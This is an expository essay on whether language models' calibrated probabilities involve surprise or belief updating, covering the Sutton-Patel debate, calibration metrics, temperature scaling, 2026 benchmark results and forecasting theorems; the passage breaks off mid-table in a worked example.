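# Calibrated Probabilities, Surprise and Belief Updating in Learned Systems

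## The question and the background it needs

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance occur. Surprise is, roughly, a system's reaction when an event goes against its prediction. Updating is changing credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities) in response to evidence. In people these mostly go together. A weather forecaster who predicts a dry day and gets rained on will notice, and will probably forecast a little differently next week. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produce probabilities, and sometimes well-calibrated ones. It is much less clear whether producing them involves anything like surprise or a change of mind, or whether a system can produce good probabilities without either.

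### The Sutton-Patel exchange

The disagreement became public in September 2025 in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

Sutton had complained that a language model in conversation doesn't predict what the other person will say back. Patel replied that you can ask it for a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer well, but didn't count this as a prediction in the "substantive sense", which requires the predictor to be surprised when it is wrong. Sutton said of language models that "they will not change because an unexpected thing has happened".

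In Sutton's view, an agent gains knowledge by predicting what will happen, seeing what does happen, and adjusting. It can keep checking its predictions this way for as long as it lives. A language model, on his account, learns from text what a person would say in a given situation rather than what will happen. Once people start using it, it gets no feedback on whether what it said was right.

Patel had two replies. He said that a model working on a maths problem will often start down one path, write that the approach is wrong, and start again, so it has some capacity to change course within a single conversation. He also suggested that predicting the next piece of text is "literally" a matter of predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton did not accept this either. He argued that the next word is what the model should say, which makes it an action rather than a forecast of what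 the world will do in return.

These replies describe different stages. A model predicts text and corrects its errors during training, whereas it changes course halfway through a problem during use, which is the stage Sutton was complaining about. A fairer test of his claim than the maths example would be a model that runs a program, gets back an error message it had given little probability, and then rewrites the program. There the contradiction comes from outside the model, while in the maths example the model is reacting to its own earlier text.

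Patel returned to the subject in October 2025, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, and conceded that models do not learn on the job, that they need vastly more data than a person, and that the human text they depend on will run out. But Patel kept the main point, that training on text is a cycle of conjecture and correction one word long, and that models already show something resembling continual learning inside a conversation. Sutton's position has changed little. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer suggested that today's assistants do learn, since they store memories about their users and pick things up in context. Sutton answered that "their weights never change."

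To see how much of this is a disagreement about facts, readers need to know what a model's weights are and what else in the model can change.

### What a language model computes

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and returns a predictive distribution. This distribution gives each token in the model's vocabulary a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to come next, and the numbers sum to 1. If the input is the question "Who directed *Fight Club*?", most of the probability might go to "David". To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the function again, which this time might yield "Fincher".

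The last step inside the network turns raw scores into probabilities. If token k has score z_k, then

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_i e^(z_i/T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting the user can choose. A low T pushes nearly all the probability onto the leading token, and a high T spreads it out. So the same network with the same input can give "David" 60% or 99% depending on a dial, which is one reason for caution about reading beliefs straight off the output. Another, which Keeling and Street stress, is that these are token probabilities. They concern which piece of text comes next. The claim that Fincher directed the film is a proposition, and getting from the one to the other takes an argument.

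The network's weights, many billions of adjustable numbers, determine the scores. Training sets them. The network receives a stretch of real text, outputs a distribution for the next token, and incurs a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, that depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

The loss is about 0.1 if the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. At a temperature of 1, the push on the actual token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave it, so the push is almost ten times as large at 0.01 as at 0.9. Patel's description is therefore close to literally correct for training, since the network's prediction is compared with the actual token and the size of the error drives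 the change.

After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed, but its context grows. The context is the text of the conversation so far, including the user's messages, any documents and the model's own replies. The predictive distribution depends on both the weights and the context, so it can change a great deal even when the weights don't. Javed, Sutton's co-founder at the company Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that more context changes the model's state, and that the model has already learned how to use a changed state to make its next prediction. Javed also accepted that Tab, the autocomplete model in the coding tool Cursor, is an exception, because its makers collect data from a great many users and then update the weights in one batch.

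In-context updating is a change in a model's predictions that comes from the context alone, while a weight update is a lasting change to its parameters. Sutton is right that most deployed models do not undergo weight updates. But if the claim is that nothing at all changes when something unexpected happens, it is wrong, because the model's predictions for the rest of the conversation can change.

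### Bayes' rule and two coins

The usual standard for how credences ought to change is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The posterior is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence (the prior), multiplied by the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose someone takes a coin from a bag without looking at both sides. It is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so the prior for "two-headed" is 1/2. They flip the coin and it comes up heads. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair one does it half the time, so the overall probability of heads was 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and the posterior for "two-headed" is (1 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. Each further head doubles the odds on "two-headed", and a single tail at any point makes the posterior 0.

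| Flips seen so far | Credence in "two-headed" | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| one head | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| two heads | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| three heads | 8/9 | 17/18 |
| any tail | 0 | 1/2 |

The right-hand column is a predictive distribution like a language model's, but with a vocabulary of two. The sequence of flips is its context.

The rule that raised the credence from 1/2 to 2/3 did not change when the head came up. A program whose code never changes could apply it, and the program's probability of heads on the next toss would still fall from 17/18 to 1/2 on seeing a tail after three heads. So frozen weights do not by themselves rule out updating, and may not even rule out ideal updating.

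But suppose that after the first tail, somebody swaps the fair coin for a two-headed one, and the next fifty flips are all heads. The frozen rule still gives 1/2 for the next flip, because the first tail reduced its credence in "two-headed" to 0 and it has no hypothesis about swapped coins. A person watching would have noticed the change long before then, and a learner that could revise the rule might adapt too. Sutton and Javed argue more generally, in what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much larger than any agent that no set of prior hypotheses will cover it, so an agent must keep revising its approximations. How much this hurts a language model depends on how wide a range of hypotheses it has. The frozen rule has only two, while a language model is trained on most of the internet, which presumably includes the idea of someone swapping a coin.

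Updating by Bayes' rule also doesn't require surprise. The tail after three heads had a probability of 1/18, and a person would likely react to it, but the calculation only multiplies and divides probabilities. It doesn't need a separate state that registers the shock and triggers the revision. Finding that a system updates its beliefs therefore doesn't show whether surprise plays any part in the updating.

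### Same outputs, different states

Philosophers standardly use the notion of a functional role to explain what it would mean for a state such as surprise to play a part in a system. A state's functional role is its pattern of causes and effects, including its effects on other internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in the system, whatever the system is made of. The entry's deliberately crude example is pain, which bodily injury tends to cause and which tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire for the pain to stop, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. One can use the notion of a functional role without accepting all of functionalism.

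The internal effects matter because they cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Take two machines that forecast flips of the coin from the bag, up to a hundred flips. Machine A stores a credence in "two-headed", revises it by Bayes' rule after every flip, and uses it to calculate its forecast. Machine B has a printed list (3/4, 5/6, 9/10 and so on) with an instruction to move down one line after each head and to answer 1/2 from then on after any tail. Their forecasts agree on every possible sequence. A's credence rises after a head and drops to zero after a tail, and other parts of the machine could use it, for instance to decide whether to accept a bet that the coin has two heads. B's place on the list carries the same information, but it feeds only the forecast, so B would need a second list to take bets.

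In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet differ in their internal processing in such a way that one is intelligent and the other is not at all. He did not think every difference in processing matters. It would be "crude human chauvinism", he wrote, to conclude that Martians were not intelligent because they reasoned by mechanisms quite different from ours. Anyone who appeals to internal processing therefore has to say which differences matter and why.

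Two networks can behave identically yet be organised differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Running such a network on every pixel draws a picture that shows the network's entire behaviour, because the pixels are its only inputs. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained another network by the conventional method to draw the same skull. The two pictures match, but the networks' internal representations look nothing alike. The bred network divides the work among its parts more tidily, while the trained one has what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation, in which single concepts are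 split into disconnected pieces and unrelated ones are tied together. Altering the weights produces much more meaningful variation in networks of the tidier kind than in fractured ones. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models may be fractured in the same way, but their evidence comes from a toy domain.

### Three senses of "genuine"

People who ask whether a model is *genuinely* surprised, or *genuinely* believes something, may be asking any of three things.

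People who ask whether a model is surprised may be asking about function. On this reading, the question is whether failed predictions cause a state in the model that does what surprise does in people and animals, such as drawing processing towards the unexpected event and prompting a revision of beliefs.

Or they may be asking whether the state belongs to a subject with beliefs. Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), argued that surprise requires more than a change of belief. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find no coin. To be surprised rather than merely startled, I must be aware of the contrast between my earlier belief and my new one, and so come to believe that the earlier one was false. Davidson concluded that creatures without language, including dogs, cannot think at all, though he admitted that his reasoning was open to challenge at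 several points.

Researchers have not settled whether language models have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even if a model's internal states represent the world, not every representation is a belief. Keeling and Street treat credences, or degrees of belief, as real mental states that help cause behaviour. They found it plausible that language models have credences, but considered the evidence inconclusive. Researchers can use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence it is processing is true, but a state could carry that information without being a credence.

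More recent evidence tends to support the view that language models have beliefs, at least in an undemanding sense. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers used one group of answers to infer a single number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other group. For highly capable models, it accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers. Weaker models were much less coherent.

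Davidson raised an objection that applies to this kind of argument. Someone who knows nothing about engineering might predict a heat-seeking missile's behaviour very well by supposing that it wants to destroy an airplane, but that supposition would still be false. The comparison with the models is imperfect, because part of Davidson's complaint was that a missile lacks a thinking creature's rich range of behaviour, and a system that can play Werewolf and assess kidney patients has a wider range than a missile. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether being predictable in this way is all there is to having a belief.

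Finally, people may be asking whether the model feels anything when it is surprised. This is a separate question because, as Keeling and Street note, one can hold that credences are functional states and that language models have them, while denying that the models feel anything.

Experiments on calibration, surprise and updating mainly test how a model functions. Researchers can measure what a failed prediction changes inside the model, block that change, and see whether the model behaves differently. The results may be evidence about whether the model has beliefs, depending on how much of Davidson's account one accepts, but they do not show whether it feels anything.

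## What calibration measures and where it comes from

Calibration is easier to measure than surprise or belief updating, because it can be measured from a list of forecasts and their outcomes without looking inside the forecaster.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the definition formally. Suppose a network gives an answer Ŷ with confidence P̂, and the right answer is Y. The network is perfectly calibrated if

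P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

so that of all the answers it gives with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. The probability runs over a whole population of questions, which means that a model can be calibrated on trivia and badly off on mathematics.

No finite test has enough answers with a confidence of exactly 0.617 to check the definition directly. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

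ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average confidence in bin b − fraction correct in bin b|

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They also asked for its estimated chance of settling each one. The model then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems that someone had already solved or that turned out to be badly posed. The model solved 9 of the other 87.

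| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Fraction solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The gap in the top row is 0.477, with a weight of 42/87. Adding the other four rows gives a very large ECE of 0.513. The ECE might have been smaller if someone else had picked the problems, because a model that keeps only the problems it rates at 50% or more will tend to keep the ones it overrates.

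ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A model might assign a confidence of 0.6 to half its answers and get 80% of them right, and assign 0.8 to the other half and get 60% right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, its ECE is 0.2. With one bin covering both, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero.

### Two forecasters and a 30% chance of rain

A forecaster can have an ECE of exactly zero and still be fairly useless. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster gives a 0.3 probability of rain every morning. Another gives 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

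The Brier score separates them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 0.3 misses by 0.7 on wet days and by 0.3 on dry ones:

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

The other forecaster misses by 0.1 on nine days in ten and by 0.9 on the tenth, whichever number they gave:

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

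To see where the difference comes from, group the days by the forecast they received. If forecast f_k went out on n_k of N days, it rained on a fraction o_k of those days, and it rains on a fraction ō of days overall, then

Brier score = Σ_k (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration despite its name, so zero is the best value. The middle term is resolution, which grows as the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the weather. The table adds a third forecaster, who agrees with the second about which days look wet but says 1 instead of 0.9 and 0 instead of 0.1.

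| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The exaggerating forecaster isn't calibrated, yet has less than half the Brier score of the one who always says 0.3. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can also easily correct the exaggeration by replacing each 1 with 0.9 and each 0 with 0.1. Relabelling can't improve the constant 0.3, because it is the same on wet days as on dry ones.

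Sol Ultra's forecasts about its own mathematics had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 0.5 every time. Splitting the score over the five bands in the table gives a reliability term of about 0.27, an uncertainty term of 0.09, and a resolution of only 0.01. Khaitan and colleagues still found some information in how the forecasts ranked the problems. A randomly chosen problem that the model solved had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 0.75 or above, and 5 of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes in all.

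### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. Temperature scaling, the simplest fix they tried, was usually the most effective. It leaves a trained network's weights unchanged and divides its raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. An engineer chooses T by running the network on fresh examples with known answers and finding the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss. They then use that T for all later predictions.

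With two possible answers, setting T to 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes about 91%, 80% becomes about 67%, and 50% stays the same.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the network's answers, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number, T, leaves the highest one highest. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that it is the only correction linear in the scores with this guarantee. They also note that the method backfires if the network gets all the fresh examples used to choose T right, because the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the network ends up assigning a probability near 1 to its top answer on every input.

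Temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of confidences across questions when there are only two possible answers. With three or more, the ranking can change, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Suppose the scores are 1, 0 and 0 on one question, and 3, 2.9 and 0 on another. At T = 1, the network's confidence is higher on the first question (0.576 versus 0.512). At T = 3, it is higher on the second (0.428 versus 0.411). This matters little in practice. When Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on image classifiers, it consistently improved calibration, but the networks' confidences separated reliable answers from unreliable ones only about as well as before.

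On a standard set of images in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues cut one network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% by changing only the temperature, leaving the network itself untouched. Copies of the network with and without the new temperature go through identical internal states on every image, including the images they get wrong, yet only the first is calibrated. Calibration is therefore no guide to what happens inside that network when a prediction fails.

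### An easy reduction in loss

Some networks don't need the repair, again because of the loss. Suppose a model answers a large batch of yes-or-no questions with 70% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.696, but it would have been 0.673 if its confidence had been 60%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and lowering the confidence on these questions is a simple way to do that, so a model that has trained for long enough has probably already learned to do it.

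Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) formalized and proved this intuition in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. They call a predictor locally optimal if no smooth adjustment of its outputs would reduce its loss by much. A locally optimal predictor is close to calibrated, and the converse also holds. Local optimality is a much weaker condition than being the best possible predictor, and the forecaster who always says 0.3 satisfies it.

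But the classifiers of 2017 were overconfident even though they had also trained on cross-entropy. Guo and colleagues noticed that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. In one network, the loss on new images rose during this phase while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. People who build classifiers care about the error rate, so they kept training. Language model developers instead watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason language models are better calibrated.

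### From tokens to meanings

This calibration concerns the next token. If the question is multiple choice and the next token is A, B, C or D, calibration on tokens is also calibration on answers. This doesn't hold for open questions, because a model can begin the same answer in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, it might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and the probability of "It's" doesn't measure the model's confidence in any answer.

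Nakkiran and colleagues got around this by sampling. They asked a model each question 50 times at temperature 1 and grouped the responses by meaning, using a second language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. The model's semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", its semantic confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

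They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They asked for answers as a word or phrase, as a full sentence, or after written-out reasoning. Nearly all the base models (models that have had only the initial training on text) were well calibrated when they answered directly, and it made little difference whether they used a word or a sentence. Calibration also depended little on size or accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated.

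Nobody had trained these models to be calibrated about meanings, so the result needs further explanation. Suppose a model's semantic confidence is 70% on questions where it is right 60% of the time. To get the easy reduction in loss, it would have to make every phrasing of its most likely answer less likely, but only on those questions. Because the model writes one token at a time, this adjustment has to begin with the first token, before the phrasing is determined. Training can teach the adjustment only if the network already represents the semantic confidence before the answer starts.

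A model must "know" its confidence before it answers in the sense that it needs an internal state from which one could easily work out how its answers would be distributed if it answered many times. It can have this state without knowing the correct answer, such as the capital of France. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when corrections based on this distribution can't reduce its loss. They also proved that a small circuit could make the corrections if it had access to the model's confidences at each stage of the answer. Their account still assumes that training will find any correction that is easy to learn, which is plausible but unproved.

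They tested the idea on base models of five sizes from one family, Qwen2.5. They added a small set of extra weights to each model and trained them to predict, immediately after reading a school mathematics problem, the distribution of answers the model would go on to give. The model tended to be well calibrated where this worked well, but not where it worked badly. This is a correlation on one set of problems, but it suggests that the information is available inside the model. It doesn't show whether any other part of the network uses that information, in the way that Machine A could use its stored credence to guide a bet.

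### What post-training and reasoning do

Few people use base models. Companies give them further training, called post-training, to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Much of this training uses rewards instead of text prediction. A model that is rewarded for each right answer does best by always giving its best guess, even if that guess is right only 60% of the time. Its semantic confidence then approaches 100%.

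Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further, with the same loss, to imitate sample responses. The third version, which was also trained on judgements of which of two responses was better, was much worse calibrated.

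Written-out reasoning also disrupted calibration, even in base models. On a hard problem, a model can't predict which answer it will reach until it has done the work, so its confidence isn't available at the first token. On school mathematics problems, a base model that reasoned was unexpectedly underconfident, because its most common answer was almost always right but often only modestly more frequent than the alternatives. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

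### Token probability and verbal confidence

Companies often withhold token probabilities, and sampling 50 answers is expensive, so most measurements of commercial models use verbal confidence, in which the researcher asks the model how sure it is. The number the model writes may not match its token probabilities, because writing "90%" is itself text prediction.

In some tests, a model's written confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares small open models that screen content for harm. The ECE of their token probabilities ranged from 0.127 to 0.368, and every model was better calibrated when it rated its confidence from 1 to 10. An overall ECE can also hide large differences between types of item. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B flagged far too much, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones.

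Token probability and verbal confidence can also respond to different things. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracks both through conversations, using the probability that a model gives to the token "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. This probability changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer, and hardly changed when someone repeated the question or agreed. Verbal confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the length of the conversation rather than the evidence. If both measures reflected a single state of confidence, we would expect them to move together more closely.

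Training can improve verbal confidence. According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it can turn most of a model's confident errors into hesitant ones, apparently by making better use of a signal the model already had. But trained confidence does not always track accuracy. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The predictions followed accuracy on questions like those in the training set, but in other subjects they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the rest. Consistency is a good guide to accuracy if a model is semantically calibrated, but it produces high confidence in the mistake when a model reliably gives the same wrong answer.

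### Measurements from 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had each model state the probability that its answer was right. Some questions called for arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The ECE was 0.067 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.069 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.086 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had the lowest ECE of all, 0.053.

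ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank the models by Brier score and treat that as calibration, but a Brier score also reflects resolution and uncertainty. The difference affects one of their conclusions, that more reasoning improves calibration. GPT-5's Brier score did fall from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. Its ECE went only from 0.078 to 0.067, which is less than the variation between runs at low effort.

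A model with an ECE of 0.07 on one set of questions can be much worse calibrated on harder ones. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard expert questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of 46% in February 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of 50%. Scale AI, which publishes the results, uses a root-mean-square error that penalises large gaps between confidence and accuracy more heavily than ECE does, but that can explain only part of the difference. Claude got 34% of these questions right and Gemini 46%, compared with 76% and 83% on ConfidenceBench, and their confidence evidently didn't fall as far as their accuracy.

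Later models show the same thing. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six companies' leading models on reading charts and on finding facts in a folder of invented financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% on the charts and got 97.1% right. On the documents it again stated about 98% but got only about 82% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the documents when the folder held only the relevant files, but underconfident on the charts, where it stated 89.3% and got 97.1% right. The document test had only 41 questions, and some of Sánchez's conclusions depend on how the answers are graded. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration on the charts seems to come more from a habit of stating about 98% confidence, which happened to match its accuracy there, than from self-knowledge.

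*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports a quick experiment from December 2026 in which recent models underestimated their general capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of overall capability. Each score estimates a single quantity rather than the model's confidence in each of a set of answers, so the scores don't measure calibration.

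### After a miss

Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Suppose the forecaster who says either 0.9 or 0.1 gives a 0.9 chance of rain for Tuesday, and Tuesday is dry. This doesn't make them miscalibrated, because one in ten of the days they give 0.9 should be dry.

The ECE and the Brier score are averages, so shuffling the days would not change them. Updating is how Tuesday's outcome affects Wednesday's forecast, so it does depend on the order. If the forecaster would make the same forecasts with or without working out what went wrong on Tuesday, both scores would also be the same. Ordinary calibration ignores what has already happened, though stricter kinds take it into account.

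## Forecasters who are calibrated and know nothing

To be calibrated, the forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every morning has to know that it rains on 30% of days. Starting in 1982, statisticians and economists proved a series of theorems showing that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that rate.

### Calibrated by one's own lights

Philip Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), started instead with a coherent forecaster, one whose credences obey the laws of probability. The forecaster begins with a probability distribution over everything they might observe. Each day they see the weather, then announce the probability of rain tomorrow given all they have seen so far.

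Suppose someone picks out a set of days to check, choosing each day before seeing its weather. They might pick every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day that follows a wet one. Among the chosen days up to day k, let p_k be the fraction on which it rained and π_k the average forecast. Dawid proved that if the chosen days never run out, then

p_k − π_k → 0

with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own initial distribution. So a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run.

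The weather may not behave as the forecaster expects. For example, the frozen rule for the coin from the bag is coherent, but its forecasts stay at 1/2 even if somebody swaps in a two-headed coin after the first tail. Before the first flip, the rule gave probability 0 to a tail followed by heads forever.

Dawid found this troubling. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days to which a forecaster gave 30%. Saying 20% next time seems sensible, but the forecaster's 30% for today already takes that record into account. Dawid concluded that forecasters who recalibrate in this way are incoherent, and that they sometimes ought to do it anyway. He saw no such dilemma for a statistical system, because people rely on one only while it seems to work, and repair or discard it when it doesn't. Engineers who apply temperature scaling to a network are making this kind of repair.

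### How to beat a fixed rule

Dawid doubted that any distribution could be both coherent and calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. His argument applies to any rule that uses the past to produce a single definite forecast. Suppose the probability of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it. If the chance of rain is 80% whenever the forecast is 0.3, those forecasts cannot be calibrated.

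Foster and Hart (2021) point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* that a cruder strategy also works, which is to make it rain whenever the forecast is under 1/2 and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 1/2, so the ECE is at least 0.5 when each forecast value has its own bin.

A forecaster may start out thinking that every long-run frequency of rain is equally likely, and that the days are independent given that frequency. After r wet days out of n, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for rain the next day.

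| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | wet |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | wet |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | wet |

It never rains after a forecast of 1/2 and always rains after any other, and this pattern continues forever. The whole sequence can be chosen before any forecasts are made, because anyone who knows the forecaster's rule can work out which sequence will make it fail. In this case, dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry day.

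The failure depends on scoring forecasts of 3/7 and 1/2 separately. A tester with a single bin for everything between 0.4 and 0.6 would see forecasts averaging about a half and rain on about half the days, and would call the forecaster well calibrated. Foster and Hart proved more generally that if the bins blend smoothly into each other, so that nearby forecasts count almost alike, some fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence.

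### Calibration by bookkeeping

When every forecast has its own bin, the forecaster has to be a little unpredictable to guarantee calibration. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that there is a randomised rule such that, for every ε > 0 and every sequence of wet and dry days, the probability of a calibration error below ε eventually exceeds 1 − ε. Each day's weather may depend on the rule and all the past forecasts, but not on that day's random draw.

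*Calibration*, a later survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a proof that treats forecasting as a game between nature and the forecaster. If nature had to announce its odds of rain beforehand, the forecaster could repeat them, rounded off, and be calibrated. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, hearing the other side's odds first brings no advantage in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise. So some randomised strategy must do just as well without hearing nature's odds.

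That proves that a strategy exists but doesn't give a recipe. Foster and Hart supply one that a person could run by hand. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and keeps a running error for each:

error = (fraction of days with this forecast that were wet) − (the forecast)

A forecast that the forecaster has not yet used has an error of 0. Each day, the forecaster follows two instructions:

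- If some forecast has an error of 0, use it.
- Otherwise, find the lowest pair of neighbouring forecasts where it has rained too often for the lower one and too seldom for the higher one. Choose between them at random, giving the lower one a probability of |e_high| / (|e_low| + |e_high|), where e_low and e_high are their errors.

If no error is 0, it must have rained on some days when the forecast was 0 and stayed dry on some days when the forecast was 1. The error is therefore positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must switch from positive to negative between some pair of neighboring forecasts.

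Suppose N = 4. On the first five days the forecaster tries 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in turn, and the weather is wet, dry, wet, dry, dry. The middle columns of the table show the error of each forecast at the start of the day.

| Day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Options | Drawn | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | 0 (20%) or 0.25 (80%) | 0.25 | wet |
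| 7 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.5 (60%) or 0.75 (40%) | 0.5 | dry |
| 8 | +1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | wet |
| 9 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.17 | −0.75 | −1 | 0.5 (82%) or 0.75 (18%) | | |

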